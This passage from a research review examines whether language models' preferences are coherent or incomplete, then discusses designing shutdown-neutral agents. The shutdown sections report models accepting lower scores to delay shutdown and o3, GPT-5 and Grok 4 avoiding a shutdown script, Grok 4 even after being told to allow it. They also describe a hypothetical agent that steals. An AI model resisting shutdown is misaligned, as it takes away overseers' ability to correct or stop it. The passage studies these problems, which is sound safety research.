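2. They fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their average win rates. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls.
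3. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve and counted how often the average shortfall was as large as the real one.

In nearly every case, the observed shortfall was larger than a single ranking with this kind of noise would produce. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles could be an artefact of combining answers to differently worded prompts, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. The shortfall was still larger than such a ranking would produce.

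They explain the cycles by aggregation. Suppose a model has three orderings, A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and uses each a third of the time. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although every ordering is transitive. Bales's company board went round in a circle for the same reason. In the full model, the probability of picking item i over item j is

Σ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

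Here πₖ is the weight of ordering k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ordering, and αₖ is the chance of answering at random. Like a multi-utility representation, this model contains several utility functions, but it uses one at a time and does not require them to agree. Its weights therefore affect how often it makes each choice, whereas the share of functions favouring an option has no meaning in a multi-utility representation.

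The next table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The fitting procedure allowed at most five orderings. A dagger marks estimates from calculations that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6† | 4.1 | 3.0 |
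| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5† | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8† | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0† | 1.1 |

The mixture usually predicted choices between new pairs of items at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

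A model whose answers fit several orderings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. City populations are matters of fact, but the answers about them from four of the seven models took more than two orderings to describe. DeepSeek-R1's main ordering put Denver 41st and two others put it third, so the mixture reflected an unstable belief about Denver. Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas also split into about three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored people of high status.

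The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. Gemma 4 needed only one ordering for the Moral Machine, but even with wording and order fixed, its average shortfall was about 3 percentage points larger than expected by chance. It may compare different pairs by different features, like the buyer who judged one pair of cars by speed and another by safety. Chawla and colleagues mention this possibility and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated between items.

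### Prices that do not add up

Some software prompts a language model to put numbers on a user's preferences and then fits a utility function to the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such numbers are consistent with one another. They gave six models a description of what a traveller or tenant wants and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

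Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $200 for room A and $260 for room B, and the rooms cost $150 and $180. The user would gain $50 from A and $80 from B. If the experimenters next ask how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally attractive, the model should answer that it would have to rise by $30. If the model answers $60 instead, no single dollar value for each room fits all three answers.

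Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions 15 times each and compared the average answers, so random variation between calls largely cancelled out. They divided the questions into nine groups by domain and user description. They could reject a single utility function in all nine groups for five of the six models, but in only four groups for Qwen 3.6, even though Qwen's answers about hotels were the furthest from any single utility function. Qwen's answers probably varied so much from call to call that the test could not rule out chance in the other five groups.

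The best-fitting utilities missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels. For each model, the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of the 48 comparisons. In those cases, the software's recommendation would depend on how its designers worded the question.

The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that their own preferences are inconsistent. Ford and colleagues also assumed that a dollar matters equally at every price, which may be false for a user on a tight budget. They had no human answers for comparison, and people are known to contradict themselves when they put prices on things.

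### Letting models decline to choose

A forced choice hides missing preferences because every answer counts as a preference, and even a decisive answer is weak evidence of one. When Buchanan and Foster offered GPT-4o two identical portfolios labelled A and B, it put more than 99% of its probability on one of the labels. Since the portfolios were identical, it was responding only to the label or its position. Averaging over both orders removes this bias but gives each portfolio a 50% share, which could mean indifference, incomparability or an even split between opposed orderings.

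In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing an option. The models first compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. In the abstract comparisons, each model gave one of these two answers 48% to 100% of the time. The models differed more in the dilemmas. Llama models still mostly picked an action, while some Mistral models almost never did, and Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time.

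Forced choice would have given all these models a full ranking of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking from the abstract questions with its ranking from the dilemmas. When they forced a choice in both, the match varied widely between models. When they allowed the extra answers in the abstract questions only, and ignored those answers when building the ranking, the match improved. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing a choice where a model would otherwise have given an extra answer had apparently added noise. When they allowed the extra answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained to rank the values reliably.

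An answer of "Depends" does not necessarily mean that the options are incomparable. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the situation, so even an agent with a complete utility function over situations could correctly answer "Depends". This explanation is less convincing for the dilemmas, which describe a situation, though they leave out details that might matter. Developers may also have trained some models not to take sides. Experimenters could use the small improvement test to check whether a model that answers "Equal Preference" is indifferent.

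Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. The models' choices rarely moved closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices consistently moved further from it.

### What reasoning changes

Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, measured how this affects their preferences, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list:

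1. For each outcome, a language model wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven steps. One example in its instructions is a generator that ranges from poor to excellent.
2. Another model checked the order of the steps, and 100 ladders passed.
3. The tested models compared every step with 30 outside statements, 20 times each, with the options in each order half the time.
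4. For each ladder and statement, this gave a curve of seven win rates. A curve passed the main test, strict monotonicity, if it never fell from one step to the next.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. But when they compared each step with the same outside statement, only 59.5% of the resulting curves showed them always picking better steps at least as often as worse ones. For example, a model might prefer step 5 to step 4 but pick step 4 over an outside statement more often than it picked step 5 over that statement.

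The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend.

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Reliable trend, without | Reliable trend, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
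| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot and Opus and Nemotron a little, but made GLM worse. With reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed about as often as the largest.

Part of the improvement may come from flat curves, which pass the test because they never fall. If a model always picked the first option, the ladder's outcome would win exactly half of its comparisons at every step, and the curve would pass. But a single odd answer can make a nearly flat curve fail. If a model picks the ladder's outcome in 139 of 140 trials, the curve passes only if the exception is at the bottom step. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend in all six models, as we would expect if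 it made answers more decisive and curves flatter. At least 22% of the curves for Opus with reasoning never fell but also had no reliable trend. A flat curve can be sensible, since a model may rank a statement about saving lives above every version of a generator, but it is little evidence that the model ranks outcomes consistently when the choice is close.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that the pass rate varied by subject. Without reasoning, it averaged 68% for life and species but only about 40% for religion and personal freedom. They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but the religion figure comes from only one ladder and the personal freedom figure from three.

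Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked a model's preferences as it reasoned. GPT-OSS 20B had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions. At the start, it assigned an average probability of 35% to the move it eventually made, and this rose to 92% over the last quarter of its reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through.

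The model's reported beliefs about the grid hardly changed while its choice was settling. Its reports were 82.8% accurate before the choice settled and 83.0% accurate afterwards. Of 682 changes in its favourite move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of its six reports about the current state was correct.

This can fit the expected utility model, in which an agent with fixed values changes its mind only when its beliefs change. The six reports covered only the current state of the grid, so they would miss what a model learns about where each move leads as it works out a route. A chess player who is still calculating learns in the same way, and Demski's value estimates describe this better than a fixed probability for each state.

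However, GPT-OSS's preferences also responded to text that added no reasons. The researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. In cases where the second choice differed from the move the model eventually made, the model always switched if its probability for the eventual move was below 70%, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its favourite in only 9.6% of cases.

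Okcu and colleagues also used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each position. After the model reasoned, its moves fitted these values and its decoded beliefs more closely, although the beliefs had become less precise. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves made before reasoning and 45% of those made afterwards, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four directions. They are therefore a poor standard for judging the model's actions, especially before it has reasoned.

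### Why the studies disagree about scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models grow. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across 20 models. The chance that three questions formed a cycle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. In their tests, GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

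One reason is that the studies compare different models. Wang and colleagues ranked models from ten developers by score on a capability index, and these models differ in age and training as well as size. Ajayi and colleagues drew their main conclusion from three sizes of one recent model. They suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make the small model's values more coherent, but they did not test this.

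Cycles also become rarer when choices become less noisy, even if the underlying ranking is no better. Suppose a model has one ranking and follows it with probability q in each pair. If it compares each pair once, three items form a cycle with probability q(1 − q), which is 21% when q is 0.7, 9% when q is 0.9 and 1% when q is 0.99. Wang and colleagues found that preferences also grow stronger with capability, which could explain at least part of the fall in cycles. The ladder test can rank models differently because one odd answer can make a curve fail and a flat curve passes.

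Position bias affects the comparison too. Because the experimenters order each pair at random, a model that always picked the first option would form cycles in a quarter of all groups of three. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For a second set of tasks, taken from professional work, it shrank to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. They consider the full results more representative because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the aim is to know how a model will behave. But a single utility function with a bonus for the first position can represent position bias, though not a real conflict between values.

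The answers models can choose from also affect whether the match between their abstract values and their choices in dilemmas appears to improve with capability. Mahajan and colleagues had capability scores for 16 models. When both the abstract questions and the dilemmas used forced choice, more capable models showed no better match. When only the abstract questions allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends", capability and the match had a rank correlation of 0.58. The relationship disappeared when the dilemmas allowed those answers too.

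### Separating noise, several orderings and incompleteness

Choices between pairs cannot always distinguish these explanations. Suppose a language model compares three of the student's options, joining the Free French (A), staying with his mother (B) and working for the local Resistance (C), and picks each option half the time in every pair. It might have one ranking in which all three have equal scores, with noise deciding each choice. It might have two rankings, A–C–B and B–C–A, and use each half the time. Or it might have no ranking and answer at random because the prompt forces it to answer.

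Further tests can separate the three. In the table, A+ is the slightly more useful post with the Free French. We assume that the model almost always picks A+ over A, and that a model without a ranking keeps what it already has if it can.

| Test | One ranking plus noise | Two orderings | No ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A+ or B | Almost always A+ | Can still be an even split | Even split |
| Offer A, B and C together | Each a third of the time | Never C | Each a third of the time |
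| Give it B and offer to swap for C | Swaps half the time | Swaps half the time | Keeps B |

The first row applies strong stochastic transitivity to the small improvement test. If A+ almost always beats A, and A is at least level with B, then under a single ranking with independent noise A+ must also beat B almost always. So when Chawla and colleagues reject a single ranking, the cause could be either incomparable options or several orderings. Incomparability could also explain the falling curves in Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, which they read as intransitivity. A model that prefers each step to the one below, but cannot rank any step against an outside statement, would also produce falling curves if it had to choose.

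The menu of three distinguishes between the other two explanations, because C comes first in neither ordering. If there were noise within each ordering, the model would choose C rarely rather than never. A preference for compromises would also make the result harder to interpret, and Buchanan and Foster found that adding an obviously inferior third option often changes how strongly a model favours one of the other two. Experimenters would have to check for such effects first.

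Another approach is to ask several questions in one conversation. If a model keeps the same ordering throughout, its answers should be consistent with each other. For example, a model that picks A over C should then pick C over B, whereas one that answers at random would do so only half the time. Chawla and colleagues' mixture does not predict this consistency, because it draws a new ordering for every comparison. Consistent answers would still be ambiguous evidence, since a model that can see its earlier answers might give later answers that match them.

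The offer to swap comes closest to measuring incompleteness directly. Experimenters should also offer swaps that the model clearly prefers, such as trading A for A+, to rule out a habit of refusing. They should then add a small bonus to the doubtful swap, as in the small improvement test. They would also have to run these tests separately for each subject, since Gemma 4's preferences, for example, required only one ordering for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes.

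## Building artificial agents with incomplete preferences

Any gaps in language models' preferences are probably accidents of training, but some researchers want to build agents with gaps on purpose. They hope such an agent would recognize when a choice is hard, or would not care when people shut it down.

### Noticing a hard choice

Wang explains that agents with several objectives usually rely on weighted sums, as driverless cars do, or on Pareto optimisation. Pareto optimisation discards an option if another does better on some objective and no worse on the rest, and leaves the remaining options unranked.

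A booking program might give Barcelona 8 points for architecture and 2 for cheapness, and Lisbon 3 and 7. With equal weights, both cities score 5, so the program treats them as equal. If Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its cheapness score rises to 7.2, the program books Lisbon, although a traveller who finds the choice hard would still be undecided. With any other weights, one city scores higher even before the price change.

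Pareto optimisation keeps both cities, but it would also keep them if the traveller were exactly indifferent. It even keeps both options in Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the second does better on cake. Engineers therefore use it to shorten a list for people to choose from. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They identified the rules that no other rule beat on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance together, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

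Wang suggests building an agent from an ensemble of reward models, each with its own defensible weights. The agent has a preference only when all the models agree, which makes the ensemble a multi-utility representation. Suppose one model gives architecture a weight of 0.6 and scores Barcelona 5.6 and Lisbon 4.6, while another gives it 0.4 and scores Lisbon 5.4 and Barcelona 4.4. Making Lisbon slightly cheaper changes neither ranking, so the agent still has no preference between the cities and passes the small improvement test.

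Wang explores this idea only in theory. One difficulty is that designers must decide which weights may vary. A traveller may not care whether an extra €10 goes on the flight or the hotel, but an ensemble whose models weigh the two costs differently would classify even that choice as hard. An ensemble would also be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Settling it

Once an agent has identified a hard choice, it can ask a person, pick at random or try to resolve the choice itself. Asking is impractical for a driverless car, which would have to hand over control in traffic. Picking at random is fine for choosing a holiday but seems wrong for Sartre's student. Wang uses "resolving" a choice to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation. The student might reconsider what matters to him until he wants to fight, whereas a coin toss would leave him as torn as before.

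Wang argues that no current AI agent can reconsider its own aims. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but they follow learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. This is a weak reason, since people did not design how they reconsider their own aims either. The test should be whether a system's deliberation can produce a preference it previously lacked.

Wang also leaves open whether designers should want this ability. An agent that can change its objectives might change them in ways its users would reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. But if we ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they may need to make those choices for reasons rather than at random.

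### Do language models have the same limit?

Wang claims that all current AI agents fail to identify incomparable options. The argument holds for a planner that ranks trajectories by a single score, but language models do not obviously work that way. A language model asked to choose between Barcelona and Lisbon can respond that the choice is hard and explain why.

Wang replies that the model is only playing the role of a decision-maker by predicting text and isn't weighing architecture against money. Wang adds that experiments on models' choices either assume complete preferences or don't distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty.

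This reply excludes language models from the argument rather than showing that it applies to them. If a model books the flights, it has made a choice in the sense that matters to the traveller. The experiments also didn't look for incomparability, so they don't show that it is absent. Slightly improving one option, or offering to swap it for another, could provide evidence of it. An agent trained with a single reward may still not rank every option against every other, and Elliott Thornley's proposal for safe shutdown depends on this possibility.

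### No stake in shutdown

An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either to keep running or to stop. Even if it were indifferent, a slightly better result from running longer would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley therefore wants to train agents that have no preference between running longer and stopping, even when running longer would bring a slightly better result.

A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that an agent goes through before shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, if it cares about paperclips, it prefers making five before shutdown at noon to making four before shutdown at noon. But it has no preference between making four before shutdown at noon and making a million before shutdown at midnight. Thornley defines preference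 by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses each with some probability.

Thornley argues that this agent would not toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown, because capable agents in the real world never choose an exact shutdown time. Whatever they do, every shutdown time has some probability, however small. They therefore choose between lotteries that cover the same shutdown times with different probabilities.

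From this, Thornley derives how the agent will choose:

1. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley adds Lederman's Negative Dominance and two further conditions, one of which rules out cycles. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries that cover exactly the same lengths.
2. An agent does not pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. Someone who has no preference among five ice cream flavours would not bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.
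3. The agent is therefore neutral. It never accepts a worse result at some shutdown time, with no better result at any other, just to change how likely each time is.
4. For each length, the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which gives a utility function for that length. Training fixes the relative scales of these functions by making the agent indifferent between suitable lotteries.
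5. If the agent's preferences are also transitive and satisfy a weak form of independence, it chooses X over Y whenever

Σ EU(X | l) > Σ EU(Y | l),

where the sums run over the possible lengths l, and EU(X | l) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at l. The probabilities of the lengths have dropped out.

In the example below, resisting shutdown costs one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely.

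| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average | Thornley's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown, while Thornley's agent allows it. Thornley's agent can still make investments. If it can give up $1 now to earn $3 later, it invests, because the sum is 3 for investing and 2 for taking the dollar.

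This agent can rank all the lotteries that cover the same lengths, so its preferences have no gaps among the options it would meet in use. Training creates gaps elsewhere in its preferences, and these matter because they later make the agent ignore the chances of shutdown.

The derivation does not cover cases where an agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up. For example, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

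### Training neutral agents

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward that teaches an agent to vary its trajectory length. The agent plays a series of rounds that look identical to it, and it can't remember earlier rounds. In round i it earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, N is the number of earlier rounds with that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, and the first factor penalises choosing the same length repeatedly.

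With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long run three times earns 0.85 for a perfect fourth round if it chooses the long run again, and 1.17 if it switches. Over 32 perfect rounds, always choosing the long run earns about 15.9 in total, while choosing by a fair coin toss earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but an agent without memory can't alternate.

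Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this method on neural networks. They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 79–21 split about 0.75, and always choosing the same length 0. Usefulness is the agent's average score at each length divided by the best possible score for that length, then averaged over the lengths it chooses.

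Cullen and colleagues trained their simplest agents to collect coins on a grid where stepping on a button delayed shutdown. They used two standard algorithms, each with the new reward and with an ordinary one. On grids the agents hadn't seen in training, those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while those trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 under both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and the researchers suggest that random choice kept the neutral agents from overfitting to those grids.

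*Towards shutdownable agents* also reports fine-tuning four language models on descriptions of tasks. In one prompt, a model could deliver an analysis worth 5 or 3 points and shut down after 50,000 steps, or deliver one worth 9 or 7 and shut down after 100,000. An October 2026 update replaced the first results, which partly reflected the order of the options. In the new tests, the trained models almost always chose the higher-scoring option for each length. Their neutrality scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. Because the measure used only eight answers per prompt, even a perfectly neutral model would have scored about 0.90.

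These results count against the idea that training with a single reward must produce a complete ranking. The models often split their choices even when the later piece of work scored several points more, so a small improvement would not have made them choose it consistently. Wang could still object that choosing at random is not the same as recognising that a choice is hard.

A harder test checked whether the models would accept lower scores to postpone shutdown. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9. Writing a script to manage its running time would cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but would lower both scores by 2. The average score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should not write the script. The table shows how often the models took such actions. The last two columns cover cases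 where the average gain was small.

| Model | Ordinary training | Neutral training | Ordinary, small gain | Neutral, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

All four models moved in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts, although nobody had trained them on choices between lotteries. General randomness does not explain the whole change, because it could not have pushed Qwen's rate below 50%. The trained models still influenced shutdown about 95% of the time or more when doing so improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other.

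However, on the main test every model still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two thirds of its answers. The models are only approximately neutral, and so far this gives weak protection. The prompts also only described shutdown, and a model might behave differently if someone were about to switch it off.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this kind of training makes agents much less useful. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten, an ordinary agent collects ten, while a perfectly neutral one averages 5.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would collect 499.5 fewer than the ordinary agent on average. This shortfall has no upper limit, although with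 two equally likely lengths it is never more than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes. She reasons that she will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases she would be richer if she didn't pay. Her argument ignores that not paying raises her chance of going to jail.

Thornley's theory answers part of this objection. In training, the agent can choose exactly how long it runs before shutdown, and it makes that choice at random. It can't choose this exactly in deployment, so there it pursues its goals as usual, except that it ignores how its actions affect when it is shut down.

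One of Thornley's examples shows that the comparison with taxes still applies to that exception. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. After honest work it has a 99% chance of staying in operation and earning another $100, but after theft the chance is only 1%. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, yet the neutral agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more at either shutdown time. Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal, which is a good answer for mistakes that do little lasting harm the first time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test the latter in future work.

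Whether this drawback is acceptable also depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen language models solved maths problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

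Thorstad concludes that such experiments give little reason to expect an agent to resist when its actions would be catastrophic and people clearly ask it to stop. But Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so the fact that models obey instructions they understand is weak evidence about those agents.

### Supervision and absolute priorities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) begins with a machine whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices. It can carry out a new proposal, do nothing or defer to her. If it defers, she either approves the proposal or switches the machine off.

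Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that its proposal is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, and that she judges correctly 90% of the time. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, so the machine defers. If it were certain that the proposal was worth 10, acting would be worth 10 and deferring only 9.

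Benavoli and colleagues prove general versions of this result. If the person never makes mistakes and communicating with her does not itself reduce utility, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the machine is certain about her utilities, deferring is never optimal. A machine that defers to a fallible person must therefore be uncertain about what she wants, though uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will defer. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that relied on a single best estimate of her utility function never deferred.

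Developers often train AI systems on forced choices, which can hide incomplete preferences in the people choosing. A person who has to choose between incomparable answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this as error and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues instead let her keep more than one option, and have the machine learn several utility functions. In one simulation, one option scored 9.1 and 8.9 on the person's two utility functions, and another scored 9.5 and 3.1. Neither option scored higher on both functions, so she kept both options. From 100 choices, the machine learned a pair of functions that would lead to the same choices. The incomplete preferences in this work are the user's, whereas Thornley's agent needs incomplete preferences of its own about being shut down, whatever its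 users prefer.

Their last requirement concerns instructions to shut down. Utilities are Archimedean if enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. If obeying an instruction is worth 1,000 and finishing a task is worth 1, then 1,001 tasks are enough to justify disobedience. Non-Archimedean utilities let one value outweigh any amount of another. The simplest kind is lexicographic, which here means comparing options on obedience first and using tasks only to break ties. If each option's utility is written as a pair (obedience, tasks), the agent prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1,000,000).

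Such preferences violate continuity. The machine ranks (1, 5) above (1, 0) and (1, 0) above (0, 5). A lottery between (1, 5) and (0, 5) is worse than (1, 0) if it carries any chance of disobedience and better if it carries none, so no such lottery is exactly as good as (1, 0).

Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so the two utilities are added together. A machine with such a utility function cannot be both useful and safe to shut down. They show that a machine can be both if the value of shutting down depends on what the person has asked for and obedience has lexical priority.

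A machine that gives obedience lexicographic priority over useful work would give up any amount of that work to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion, and could spend all its time checking for instructions. This priority also doesn't, by itself, remove the machine's motive to discourage people from telling it to stop. The machine can obey whether they tell it to stop or to continue, but it finishes more tasks if they tell it to continue. Thornley's neutrality addresses that motive.

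### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. The people a system affects would negotiate those norms. For example, a good accountant does not prepare a false tax return, even if the client would prefer one. On this view, developers do not need to find a complete ranking behind a person's inconsistent choices.

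Wang defends preference-based methods on the practical grounds that data about people's choices are plentiful, whereas the alternatives depend more on experts and are therefore less democratic. The worry about democracy is weaker if the people affected actually negotiate the norms.

Wang also argues that norms reintroduce hard choices. A medical assistant that owes its patients both honesty and comfort may have no answer that fully provides both, and its role may not specify how to weigh them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a role can include procedures for such conflicts, such as asking patients how much they want to know. That helps when there is time to ask and the patient can answer.

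A defender of preference models can also represent the norms themselves. A ban on false tax returns could have lexical priority, and a conflict between honesty and comfort could be represented as a set of utility functions that disagree. But a flexible enough representation can fit almost any norm, so this does not explain why the accountant should refuse the client. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose where an AI system's standards should come from, but developers who accept the proposal must still decide how the system should handle conflicts between those standards. Constitutional AI, which trains language models on written principles, illustrates the difficulty. According to Wang, it settles the trade-offs between principles during training, with a reward model that gives each answer a single score.
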